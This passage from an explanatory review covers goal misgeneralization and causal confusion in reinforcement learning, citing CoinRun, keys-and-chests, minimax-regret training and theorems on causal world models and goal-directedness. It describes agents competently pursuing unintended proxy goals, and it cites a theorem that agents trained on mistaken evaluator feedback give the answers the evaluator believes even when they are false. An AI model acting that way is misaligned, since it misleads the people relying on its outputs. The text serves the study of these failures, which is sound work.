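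More deliberate exploration could visit the informative states with less noise. Lyle, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Resolving Causal Confusion in Reinforcement Learning via Robust Exploration*, found that many reinforcement learning algorithms become causally confused when they explore too little, including those with *PAC-MDP* guarantees, which limit how many steps an agent is likely to spend acting much worse than the best policy. These guarantees concern reward in the training environment, where an agent can do well for the wrong reasons. Lyle and colleagues' method explores to test causal hypotheses, and it avoided causal confusion better than existing approaches in a range of tasks. In Key2Door, a useful test would be to walk to the door without the key.

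Another approach, *Explore-Go* (2024), starts each training episode with a period of pure exploration. An agent that acts optimally in every state it could reach during training will also succeed if a test starts in one of those states, as in the altered Key2Door. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that more varied exploration and replay improved performance on such tests, and also on similar tasks that the agent could not have reached in training. If the test is the same as training, however, an agent only has to act well in the states that the best policy visits, and learning about other states may waste the network's capacity.

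### The advantage function

Suau argues that the advantage function, a standard part of many reinforcement learning algorithms, already reduces policy confounding. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO adjust the probability of an action in proportion to a score, which can be the Q-value or the advantage. The *Q-value*, Q(s, a), is the expected total reward after taking action *a* in state *s*. The *advantage* is the Q-value minus the average value of acting under the current policy. Both scores give the same average update with unlimited samples, but they can produce different results in practice because training uses small batches.

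Suppose the agent's representation Φ keeps only its location. The average value then covers every state with that location, and Suau proves that

A(s, a) = (1 − p) × (Q(s, a) − Q̃).

Here *p* is the probability of being in that state and taking that action, given Φ(s), and Q̃ is the average Q-value of all other state-action pairs with the same Φ. Subtracting the average value, *p*Q + (1 − *p*)Q̃, from Q gives the formula. The more likely a pair becomes, the closer its advantage is to zero.

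Suau calculated these scores for moving right in the cell next to the door in Key2Door:

| Situation | Q-value | Advantage if the agent makes the best move 50% of the time | Advantage if it does so 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the key | 1 | 0.305 | 0.006 |
| Lacks the key | 0 | −0.695 | −0.994 |

With Q-values, every success makes the agent more likely to move right in that cell, while a failure has a score of 0 and changes nothing. With advantages, failures produce a strong correction and routine successes have almost no effect. The correction still occurs only when the agent reaches the door without the key, which almost never happens late in training. By then, the main benefit of using advantages is probably that routine successes no longer overwrite what the network learned earlier.

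Suau tested this with PPO and a simpler method, REINFORCE, in the same three mazes, again with ten seeds. In this version of Key2Door, the agent could see whether it had the key. PPO agents trained on advantages did well in the original and altered mazes, while those trained on Q-values did poorly in the altered ones. REINFORCE gave similar results. In the T-Maze, the agent trained on advantages kept using several equally short routes, while the one trained on Q-values settled on one route per color. More varied data may therefore explain part of the difference.

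PPO failed in the earlier experiments even though it normally uses advantages. Suau suspects the cause is *normalization*, a common step that subtracts the batch's average advantage and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose a batch contains ten moves by an agent that has the key and is next to the door. Nine are moves to the right with an advantage of 0.006, and one is a move to the left with an advantage of −0.044. After normalization these become about 0.33 and −3, so the routine moves to the right again have a large effect. In the experiments, PPO agents trained with normalized advantages did poorly in the altered Key2Door.

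Larger batches helped agents trained on Q-values in Key2Door and Diversion but made little difference in the T-Maze. Suau's theorem assumes that the algorithm estimates Q-values for the full state, at least partly from actual returns. The theorem would not hold in this form if a network with the same limited representation estimated them. Suau cautions that training on advantages doesn't guarantee a causal representation, and draws no conclusions about complex tasks from three mazes designed to expose the problem.

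### Wrong goal or wrong state?

Policy confounding is defined by what a representation predicts, not by goals. In Diversion, the agent in the bottom row acts as if it were in the top row, which looks like a failure to recognize its state. The other two mazes are less clear. An agent that goes to the door without the key may be trying to open the door, wrongly treating its location as proof that it has the key, or it may just be trying to reach the door. Both descriptions predict the same movements in the altered maze.

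In the T-Maze, the signal is part of the state but also tells the agent which goal to pursue, so an agent that loses track of the signal can look as if it has changed goals. Suau and colleagues imagine an office robot that normally fetches coffee by a direct corridor and makes copies in the printer room. When someone blocks the corridor, the robot has to go through the printer room to get coffee, and it returns with copies. It may have learned that being in the printer room means someone wants copies, but to an observer it seems to be pursuing the wrong task.

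Both agents had learned not to use information that was available to them. The signal was still in the T-Maze agent's input when its influence disappeared, and the later version of Key2Door showed the agent whether it had the key. Policy confounding therefore most directly describes how an agent fails to distinguish states that require different actions. To determine whether the T-Maze agent also has a different goal, researchers would need tests in which "go to the goal that matches the signal" and "go to the end of this route" predict different behavior even for an agent that has misjudged the signal.

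## Is goal misgeneralization a form of confounding?

*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when a learner trained with correct feedback competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. The usual example is the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin. In its training levels, the level length L is a confounder because it determines the positions of both the wall (W) and the coin (C). The reward Y depends only on the coin, but the wall correlates with the reward through the path W ← L → C → Y, so a learner might attribute the coin's reward to the wall.

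In their work on reward confusion, Chen and colleagues write that causal confusion can make agents optimize for incorrect goals, and they give CoinRun as an example. Langosco and colleagues compare the problem to classifiers that use unreliable features, and suggest that methods for learning invariant predictors might help. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) draw the comparison in the other direction, describing a classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture as competently pursuing the goal of detecting snow. Some researchers go further and treat every misgeneralized goal as a result of causal confusion.

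The proposal predicts that the agent will stop heading for the wall if an engineer places the coin at random. Random placement removes the arrow from L to C, which breaks the path, so the wall no longer carries information about the reward.

### Moving the coin during training

Langosco and colleagues tested this by training agents with different shares of levels in which the coin was placed randomly. They counted runs where the agent died or got stuck separately from runs where it missed the coin but reached the end of the level. Only the second kind of failure counts as goal misgeneralization. It became much rarer when just 2 percent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, and more randomization reduced it further.

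An agent can also touch the coin by accident, so failure rates should be compared with a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a *CoinRun* agent with the coin always at the right, then tested it on 50,000 levels with random coin positions. The agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of them, while a simple program that always moved right, with some jumps, got it in 55.50 percent. They think the agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava. In a replication with ten random seeds, Shah and colleagues found that the original kind of agent earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible.

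The prediction about randomization is therefore correct, but the size of the effect at 2 percent is surprising if the problem is a biased association. If the generator in the simplified two-place game ignores the wall in a fraction *p* of levels and is equally likely to put the coin in either place, the correlation between the wall's place and the reward's place is 1 − *p*. At 2 percent, the correlation is still 0.98, so a learner that credited the wall in proportion to it would hardly change.

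The lost reward is small too. If an agent that ignores the coin misses it in 41 percent of the randomized levels, as Armstrong and colleagues' agent did, then randomizing 2 percent of levels lowers its average reward by about 0.08 of the 10 points available per level. The sharper change between 0 and 2 percent is that the training set goes from having no levels that separate the two goals to having some. In a training set of 100,000 levels, 2,000 would be randomized.

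How much randomization an agent needs also varies between games. In Shah and colleagues' version of CoinRun, placing coins at random in the last 20 percent of the level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese in a maze, placing the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner. The mouse kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large. The two games have the same causal graph, so the graph can't explain this difference.

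### No estimate to correct

Confounding normally biases an estimate, as in the earlier example where unlimited data gave 0.82 for an effect whose true value was 0.5. When the coin is always at the wall, the problem is instead a lack of overlap. Crediting the coin, the wall or a mixture of the two fits the training data equally well, so the data don't favor a wrong answer over the right one.

If the coin is sometimes away from the wall, an analyst has no bias to correct either, because the coin's position is observable and conditioning on it blocks the path from the wall to the reward. An agent may still prefer the wall because it is easier to learn, but that preference comes from how the agent learns rather than from confounding in the data.

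*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes the problem without mentioning a common cause. Under its definition of *goal-environment ambiguity*, a set of training distributions is ambiguous between two goals if both goals have the same optimal policies in every distribution. The paper treats a change of distribution as an intervention on the environment, such as moving the coin. It proves that if a training method might produce any agent that is optimal in training, and the two goals diverge badly outside training, the method might produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal.

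The proof uses an agent that is optimal for the wrong goal everywhere. Because the two goals have the same optimal policies in training, this agent is also optimal for the right goal there, and the method might produce it. In some new distribution, it performs very badly on the right goal. The result would still hold if the coin and wall coincided because the levels were filtered, with no confounder. It assumes that the training method does not favor any of the agents that do best in training, so it doesn't show how likely the bad outcome is.

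### When the goal is an input

The confounding model can be applied more literally in *goal-conditioned* reinforcement learning, where the agent receives a description of the desired outcome and earns a reward when the state matches it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues argue in *DSAP* (2026) that a hidden variable can influence both the state and the goal. For example, if a robot has learned to lift a cube and then has to lift a ball, the change in shape affects both what the robot observes and what it has to achieve. This gives the path state ← shape → goal → action.

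Adjusting for shape would block the path, but the method can't observe it. Wang and colleagues use a stand-in, which is a learned causal graph of how the current state and action influence the next state. Their program averages over several sampled graphs, first to simplify the state and then to choose the action. The table gives average success rates on three changed robot tasks, over ten random seeds:

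| Method | Lift a ball after training on a cube | Wipe a table with more friction | Stack blocks of a new shape and color |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSAP | 94.6% | 96.9% | 89.9% |
| Best of seven other methods | 90.1% | 81.6% | 86.9% |
| DSAP with a deliberately wrong graph | 77.4% | 75.6% | 81.3% |

The right graph clearly helped, although its lead over the best alternative in the first and third tasks is smaller than the typical variation between runs. But the "goal" in this work is a variable that engineers give the agent, so it can appear in a graph, unlike the learned objective. A robot that drops the ball has failed its assigned task, and the tests don't check whether it was pursuing a different goal. The extra friction also does more than break a spurious correlation, because it changes the physics of the task. Wang and colleagues' proof that the graph is identifiable assumes faithfulness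 and that all state variables are observable, so it covers the graph of the dynamics but not the hidden variable behind the confounding.

### Proxies that cause the reward

Other misgeneralized goals involve no spurious feature. In the *keys-and-chests* game, an agent picks up keys in a maze and uses each one to open a chest. Only opening a chest earns a reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only show how many it is carrying.

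Suppose a training maze has four keys and eight chests. The agent can earn at most the smaller of the two numbers, so adding a fifth key would raise the maximum reward from 4 to 5. Keys therefore do cause reward here. In a test maze with eight keys and four chests, adding another key would not change the maximum. A key's effect depends on whether there is a chest left for it to open, and training never included a maze with more keys than chests.

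A method that removes spurious features would therefore keep the keys, and it should, because an agent that couldn't see them would struggle to open any chests. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys is easier to learn because the agent gets keys more often than it gets rewards.

Shah and colleagues describe a similar case in which the agent changes its own environment. The agent chops trees in a small grid that holds up to ten. It gets 1 point for each tree, so chopping directly causes every reward throughout training. New trees appear faster when more are left standing: the chance of a new tree at each step is about 29 percent with nine trees, 9 percent with one, and one in a million with none. Early in training the agent was so clumsy that chopping faster always earned it more reward. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly every tree and earned almost nothing for a long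 time before it learned to leave some standing.

In another of their examples, the confounding graph fits exactly, but removing the correlated feature would be a mistake. An agent has to visit colored spheres in an order it isn't told, and a partner that knows the order sometimes shows the way. The hidden order causes both the partner's path and the agent's rewards. Following the partner is a good strategy because it saves the agent from finding the order by trial and error. But when Shah and colleagues substituted a partner that always went the wrong way, the agent kept following it and scored far worse than a random policy, even though its inputs included the penalties it had just received. It needed a reason to stop following, such as training with some unreliable partners.

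Conversely, an agent can confuse cause and effect without acquiring a different goal. In the Atari game Pong, the opponent's paddle is programmed to line up with the ball. Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025) show in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* that a trained agent used the opponent's paddle to locate the ball. When they hid the opponent, the agent moved the wrong way and missed. The simplest explanation is that the agent had lost track of where the ball was but was still trying to return it.

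Their own method for extracting a causal model of the game made a related error. In the extracted model, the opponent's movement depended on the ball's speed, because that rule was simpler than the true one and almost always gave the same answer. They suggest changing the ball's speed directly to see whether the rule for the opponent's movement changes too.

### The monster gridworld

In all these games, the training situations failed to separate two goals. Shah and colleagues built another game, the *monster gridworld*, in which the rewards did contain enough information to tell the goals apart. It has apples, shields and monsters that chase the agent. The agent gains 1 point for an apple and loses 1 point for colliding with a monster without a shield. A shield earns nothing by itself, but in a collision it destroys the monster and is used up.

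Some agents trained on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always around and shields were valuable. In 200-step tests, these agents kept collecting shields after they had destroyed the monsters and the shields were useless, and they collected fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes.

The training rewards distinguished apples from shields, since agents scored for eating apples but not for picking up shields. Someone who fitted a reward function to the training records could have found the right one. But reinforcement learning adjusts a policy, and in 25-step episodes "prefer shields" worked almost as well as "prefer shields while there are monsters". These two policies differ only when the monsters are gone, which rarely happened in training.

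So overlap is missing here too, but in the situations the agent faced rather than in the features that determine the reward. More episodes of the same length might not have helped, since the agents had trained for at least 3 billion steps and their performance had stopped improving. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did encounter a world without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

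### One environment, different goals

A causal graph of the environment does not determine which objective an agent learns. The graph is the same for every agent trained in that environment, but experiments with colored objects show that two agents trained in the same way may pursue different things.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 tests. Unlike in CoinRun, it isn't clear which feature is spurious, because the designers could have meant "yellow things" or "lines". The training game had no yellow gems or red lines, so its reward function didn't have to specify a reward for either.

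Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) examined this preference in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, using more than 1,000 agents and 10 million test episodes. They simplified the maze to make training about 60 times faster, then trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, varying only the random seed, which determines the network's initial weights and the generated training levels. Most of these agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but several had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many agents chose it, while others still chose the gem. In both comparisons, most agents still navigated well.

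This happens because the agents receive each image as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can find a yellow line using only the red channel or only the green one. Both work equally well in training, but an agent that uses the green channel can't see a red line properly. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents in mazes with a black background and offered them a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many showed no strong preference.

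This explanation is incomplete. An agent's preference for green lines over red ones accounted for only 56 percent of the variation in how strongly it preferred a yellow gem to a red line. Some agents were also outliers. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, exactly one was both highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

Even parts of the same agent can learn different proxies. The CoinRun agents had a *critic*, which estimates future reward, and an *actor*, which chooses the moves. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. When they made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. Although both had trained on the same levels, the critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had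 learned to go right.

Training history matters as well. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* studies 298 agents trained to reach objects of a particular color and shape, some of them in two stages with different objects. After training, the researchers offered each agent 276 pairs of objects. The agents chose consistently enough that, in about 90 percent of new pairs, a single score per object predicted which one an agent would choose more often. Shape usually mattered more than color, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found.

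The paper also models how these preferences form. In a simplified version, an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Each training stage raises the value of the rewarded object to a fixed target, and divides the increase among its features in proportion to the square of their *salience*, or how readily the network learns them. If the target is 5 and the salience is 1 for colors and 2 for shapes, an agent trained to reach red crosses values red at 1 and crosses at 4, even though color and shape predicted the reward equally well. The model then gives odds of exp(4 − 1), or about 20 to 1, that the agent will choose a blue cross over a red ring.

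Now suppose the agent has a second stage with red rings. These are already worth 1 because they are red, so training adds only 4 more points, of which 0.8 goes to red and 3.2 to rings. Reversing the two stages gives a different result:

| Order of training | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red crosses, then red rings | 1.8 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Red rings, then red crosses | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.0 |

In a choice between a blue cross and a blue ring, the first agent would choose the cross 69 percent of the time and the second would choose the ring equally often, even though both have met the same tasks with the same causal structure. In the real agents, too, old values persisted and made it harder for new ones to form. But task order explained only a small part of the overall variation, since a version of the model that ignored it predicted the agents' choices nearly as well. Each agent also had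 only one random seed, so chance may explain some of the differences between training histories.

### Finding situations that separate the goals

A graph can help an engineer decide what to change in training, even though it can't predict which of these goals an agent will learn. In CoinRun, the engineer should cut the arrow from the level's length to the coin. For the yellow line, the engineer should add yellow gems and red lines, and decide how much reward each gives. Sometimes the arrows aren't enough. In keys-and-chests, keys → chests opened → reward is a correct graph of both the training and the test mazes, so an engineer also needs to know that each chest uses up one key to see that spare keys would be informative.

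Armstrong and colleagues show that a learner may need little extra information once such situations are available. Their agent explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving rewards. A proprietary algorithm compared these levels with the agent's training data and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person then looked at one picture for each candidate and chose the correct one, which takes a single bit of information. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70 percent of levels, compared with 59.13 percent for the ordinary agent. An agent that pursued the average of the two candidates, with no human choice, got it in 65.42 percent.

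Their algorithm still needed levels where the coin was away from the wall. If such levels are rare, an engineer can search for them automatically, even without knowing what the proxy is. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proposes searching for them using *regret*, the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets. An adversary chooses levels with high regret, and the agent trains on them to reduce it.

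Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99 percent of training mazes, and reaching it is worth 1 point. An agent that always goes to the corner averages 0.99. If training may stop anywhere within 0.02 of the best average, it can stop with this agent. The paper's first theorem generalizes the example. It shows that ordinary training can produce an agent that fully pursues the proxy when levels that distinguish the proxy from the goal are no more common than the error allowed in training. An adversary would choose only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, where the same agent has a regret of 1.

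The second theorem gives a guarantee for *minimax regret* training, which minimizes worst-case regret. If the agent sees the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level, so the minimum is zero. An agent within 0.02 of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most 0.02 on any mix of levels, including any it meets after training.

The researchers tested the idea in three small grid games, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001 to 10 percent. Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels misgeneralized until the share was about 10 percent in a cheese-in-the-corner game and in keys-and-chests, but it needed only 1 percent in a game where the cheese usually sat on a dish. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods generalized correctly at 1 percent, and some did so at lower shares. Training with the most flexible adversary, which also edits existing levels, was robust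 in all three games at every nonzero share tested, provided that the adversary had the exact best reward for each level.

In practice, an adversary usually has to estimate the best possible reward in a level from the highest reward the agent has ever achieved there. This estimate failed in keys-and-chests. If a maze allows 3 points but the agent has never earned more than 1, and still earns 1, the estimated regret is 0 when it should be 2. The adversary then passes over the mazes that would correct the agent. With estimated regret, the level-editing adversary did worse than ordinary training in this game.

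The approach also assumes that the agent can train in situations that distinguish the intended goal from others. When the generator never produced such situations, the adversary succeeded only if its edits could create them. That is feasible in a grid game, but Shah and colleagues point out that many features of the real world stay fixed throughout training. They imagine an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's meetings with friends before the COVID-19 pandemic, when all the meetings took place in restaurants. It may have learned to book restaurants rather than to follow Alice's preferences, and to find out, its designers would have had to think of testing it in a scenario like a pandemic.

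This also assumes that the rewards in these unusual situations are correct. They may be the least reliable, because designers write and check a reward function with ordinary cases in mind. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves a theorem about agents that learn to answer questions from an evaluator's feedback. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally will give the answers the evaluator believes, even when they are false. An adversary that sought out levels with such errors would give the agent more practice at reproducing them.

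## Does learning the causal structure settle what an agent wants?

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved that an agent that performs well under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. Their proof takes the agent's goal as known, so it does not show that an agent with a causal model will pursue the right goal. For example, an agent that runs past a coin may not know that coins cause the reward. Learning this might lead it to pursue the coin, but the theorem does not establish that it would.

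### Reading a causal model from choices

An ice-cream seller in the seaside town from the earlier example shows how the proof works. Each day the seller decides whether to open, without seeing the weather or anyone's clothes. Opening earns 1 if the day's only customer wants ice cream and loses 1 if not, and staying closed earns 0. Of the people who choose to wear shorts, 77 percent want ice cream, but if everyone had to wear shorts, only 57.5 percent would want it.

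An observer can work out whether the seller knows this by announcing changes to the town and watching the seller's decisions. Suppose that with probability *q* everyone has to wear shorts, and otherwise something puts everyone off ice cream. If *p* is the chance that the customer wants ice cream under the shorts rule, opening earns an average of

q(2p − 1) − (1 − q) = 2pq − 1.

The best decision switches from closed to open at *q* = 1/(2*p*). If the seller switches at 87 percent, the observer can infer that *p* is 57.5 percent. The same test works for other changes:

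| Announced change | Customer wants ice cream | Change it is mixed with | Seller switches at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wears shorts | 57.5% | Nobody wants ice cream | q = 87% |
| Nobody wears shorts | 57.5% | Nobody wants ice cream | q = 87% |
| The sun is out | 90% | Nobody wants ice cream | q = 56% |
| The sun is not out | 25% | Everyone wants ice cream | q = 67% |

The first two rows show that shorts have no effect, and the last two show that the sun does. A seller who relied on the correlation would use 77 percent for the first row and switch at 65 percent. With *q* at 75 percent, this seller would open and lose an average of 0.14 a day.

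Richens and Everitt's Theorem 1 extends this method to any finite number of variables, each with finitely many values. The proof fixes all variables but one, finds where the best decision switches, and works backward from the direct causes of the agent's utility to the causes of those variables. This recovers the graph and the probabilities for everything that influences the utility, including variables the agent never observes. There are exceptions of measure zero, such as a variable that affects how much the payoff varies but not its average.

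The second theorem allows the agent some regret. If the seller's average regret may be as high as 0.05, the switching point in the first row could be anywhere from 83 to 91 percent, and the observer's estimate of *p* could be anywhere from 55 to 61 percent. When regret is small, the error grows in proportion to the regret, and the observer may miss weak causal effects.

This result is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because good decisions under interventions carry information that passive records lack. It doesn't guarantee that training will produce a robust agent. Richens and Everitt point out that if the training data can't identify the causal model, an agent can't learn the model from that data and so can't adapt to all of these changes.

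### What the proof takes for granted

The observer needs to know the seller's utility function to convert switching points into probabilities. Suppose another seller loses 2 on a bad day and wrongly believes that the shorts rule would make 77 percent of people want ice cream. This seller also switches at about 87 percent, since 2/(3 × 0.77) ≈ 0.87. The observer therefore can't use the first row of the table to tell a well-informed seller from a misinformed one with more to lose.

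In this case, the observer can tell the sellers apart with another test, which mixes days when everyone wants ice cream with days when nobody does. Beliefs about shorts and sunshine no longer matter, so the first seller opens when the chance of a good day exceeds 50 percent, and the second when it exceeds 67 percent. But the observer must already know that both sellers care only about sales. As *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes, the theorem takes the utility as given and recovers the model. It doesn't show whether or how the agent represents that model internally.

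The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't influence the environment variables that affect its utility. The ice cream example meets this assumption because opening the stall doesn't make anyone want ice cream. Most classification tasks also meet it, but a game in which the agent's moves change its position doesn't. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to tasks that violate the assumption, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up titled *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.

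The agent must perform well under all mixtures of *local* interventions, which change a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable. The agent may know which change has occurred. For example, a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain drug has to make good decisions without first experimenting on the patients. The observer can consult the agent's policy as often as necessary. *Math for AI safety* lists the open problem of how many experiments the observer would need if each one revealed only a single sampled action.

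### Agents that can follow many instructions

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result for agents whose actions change the state of the environment. The environment's dynamics stay fixed, but the agent is given different goals, each made up of steps such as reaching one state and then another. For every goal with up to *n* steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The result also assumes that the agent sees the full state and that every state can be reached from every other.

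The proof again relies on switching points. Suppose pulling a lever sometimes turns on a light. An observer tells a robot to either press the left button and then get the light at most *k* times in 100 pulls, or press the right button and then get it more than *k* times. The robot's first press shows which outcome is more likely. If the robot switches from right to left when *k* rises from 29 to 30, the light comes on about 30 percent of the time.

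In general, the observer can recover each transition probability *P* with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For *P* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.075 with 101 steps and 0.0075 with 10,001. For an event with a probability of 0.01, the bound with 101 steps is 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may not need to know that the event is possible. A second theorem shows that if an agent pursues only goals it must achieve on the next step, its policy gives no information about the transition probabilities, even if the agent is optimal.

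Richens and colleagues tested a version of their procedure in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. At every goal length, their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error in the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Several papers examine how generally this result holds. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that act randomly or see only part of the state, and shows that goals offering just two alternatives are enough. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that aren't told which task or environment they face, so any knowledge of it has to be in their memory. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) studies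 policies that are optimal for a single reward function, which is closer to the situation of an agent trained on one game, and finds that they contain only partial information about the environment.

An agent can also follow every such instruction without knowing the full causal structure. Transition probabilities describe how likely each next state is, but they usually don't show which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

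### One causal model, two goals

Richens and colleagues relate their result to two older problems. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a model. Their method recovers a model from a policy and a goal, so using it to discover an unknown goal would be circular.

Richens and Everitt's third theorem shows that an agent with a correct causal model can work out the best policy for *any* utility function over the variables in the model, so you can't tell from the model which utility function the agent has.

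In the two-place coin game, suppose that the generator puts the coin and the wall at the far end 90 percent of the time. Two agents know exactly how the generator works, that moving the coin doesn't move the wall, and that only the coin earns points. One wants to reach the coin and the other wants to reach the wall. They have to choose a place without seeing the level, but they know about any intervention:

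| Intervention | Agent that wants the coin | Agent that wants the wall |
|---|---|---|
| None | Far | Far |
| Coin moved near | Near | Far |
| Wall moved near | Far | Near |
| Both moved near | Near | Near |

Both agents make the best choice for their own goal in every row. The second agent ignores the coin even though it knows the coin earns points. An observer who wrongly assumed that the first agent wanted the wall would conclude from the second row that the agent believed moving the coin also moved the wall.

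This limits what we can learn from the theorems about goal misgeneralization. If we measure regret by the coin, an agent that runs past it has high regret, and we can't conclude that it has a causal model. If we measure regret by the wall, the same agent may have low regret, but then we have already assumed what it wants.

### Would the system adapt?

Another approach defines goals by intervention. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

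In the main example, a mouse stands between two squares. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way 25 percent of the time. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, while going left gets it with probability 0.3. If the cheese is instead on the left 90 percent of the time, or if the ice makes the mouse slip 75 percent of the time, these probabilities swap. A mouse that learns of the change and goes left is adapting to the consequences of its actions.

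Kenton and colleagues call the lasting rules, such as how often the mouse slips, *mechanisms*. Their test changes these rules and lets the mouse learn about the change, for example over repeated trials. They distinguish this from moving the cheese once, after the mouse has settled on a policy.

Further interventions separate ends from means. Suppose an experimenter makes the chance of getting cheese the same wherever the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithm correctly identifies decisions and goals under five assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change and that the experimenter can make any variable follow any deterministic function of its direct causes.

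A trained network with fixed weights usually fails this test. Kenton and colleagues compare it to a thermostat, which would keep switching the heater on even if the heater started to cool the room. The thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent. Likewise, the process that trains a reinforcement learning policy is an agent by this definition, though the policy itself generally isn't.

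If engineers scattered the coins in CoinRun and retrained from scratch, the new policy would pursue coins. The test would therefore identify the coin as the goal of the training process, which the engineers already knew. It wouldn't explain why the original network, with its weights unchanged, runs to the wall.

But some networks can adapt without retraining. Lampinen and colleagues trained a network to experiment on new causal systems, and it used the results to choose later actions. A language model can respond to a description of what has changed. Researchers could apply the test directly to these networks if they interpret each change correctly and respond to it well.

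### Scoring goals by how well they predict

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure that doesn't require the system to adapt. Their *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG, is the degree to which a utility function predicts a policy's actions better than random guessing does. For each level of average utility, they take the most random policy that achieves it. The score comes from whichever of these policies best predicts the real one:

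MEG = average of [log(predicted probability of the action) − log(1 / number of actions)].

Suppose a mouse sees the cheese and goes toward it 80 percent of the time. The best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8, for an average log probability of −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69. Doubling the utility doesn't change the score, and a system scores zero for any outcome it can't influence.

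Researchers can compute MEG for a network with fixed weights, but they have to be able to run other policies in the same environment. The score also depends on which situations they include. Take an agent in the two-place coin game that can see the level and always goes to the wall:

| Levels used for the test | Score for "reach the wall" | Score for the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Coin always at the wall | 0.69 | 0.69 |
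| Coin placed at random in 2% of levels | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Coin placed at random in every level | 0.69 | 0 |
| Coin never at the wall | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The last row looks strange because, under MEG, consistently avoiding something is as goal-directed as consistently seeking it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative for policies that do worse than random, which would correct this row. They also suggest that interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones. The third row shows why this could help, but they leave it to future work.

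Even when the environment stays the same, the best-scoring goal may not be the one the designers rewarded. MacDermott and colleagues computed optimal policies for a small grid world with a cliff. When they enlarged the goal from one square to two, the score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 21.4, while the score for the best utility function a neural network could find fell only from 34.3 to 32.1. The policies always headed for the nearest goal square, so a utility function that rewarded only that square predicted them better than the true reward did.

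Researchers also have to choose which outcomes to consider. With a flexible enough utility function, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for "wanting" its own actions, so the measure isn't informative about a language model's preference for the text it writes. The measure also can't always separate ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent affects a later outcome only through an earlier one, it scores at least as high for the earlier outcome. Kenton and colleagues' interventions could separate the two, but only in a system that adapts.

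### Predicting decisions in a new environment

People may not need to fully know an AI system's goal to use it safely if they can rule out dangerous actions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate when past behavior is enough to rule them out. They assume the agent maximizes a known utility according to some internal causal model that correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the original environment. They call such an agent *grounded*.

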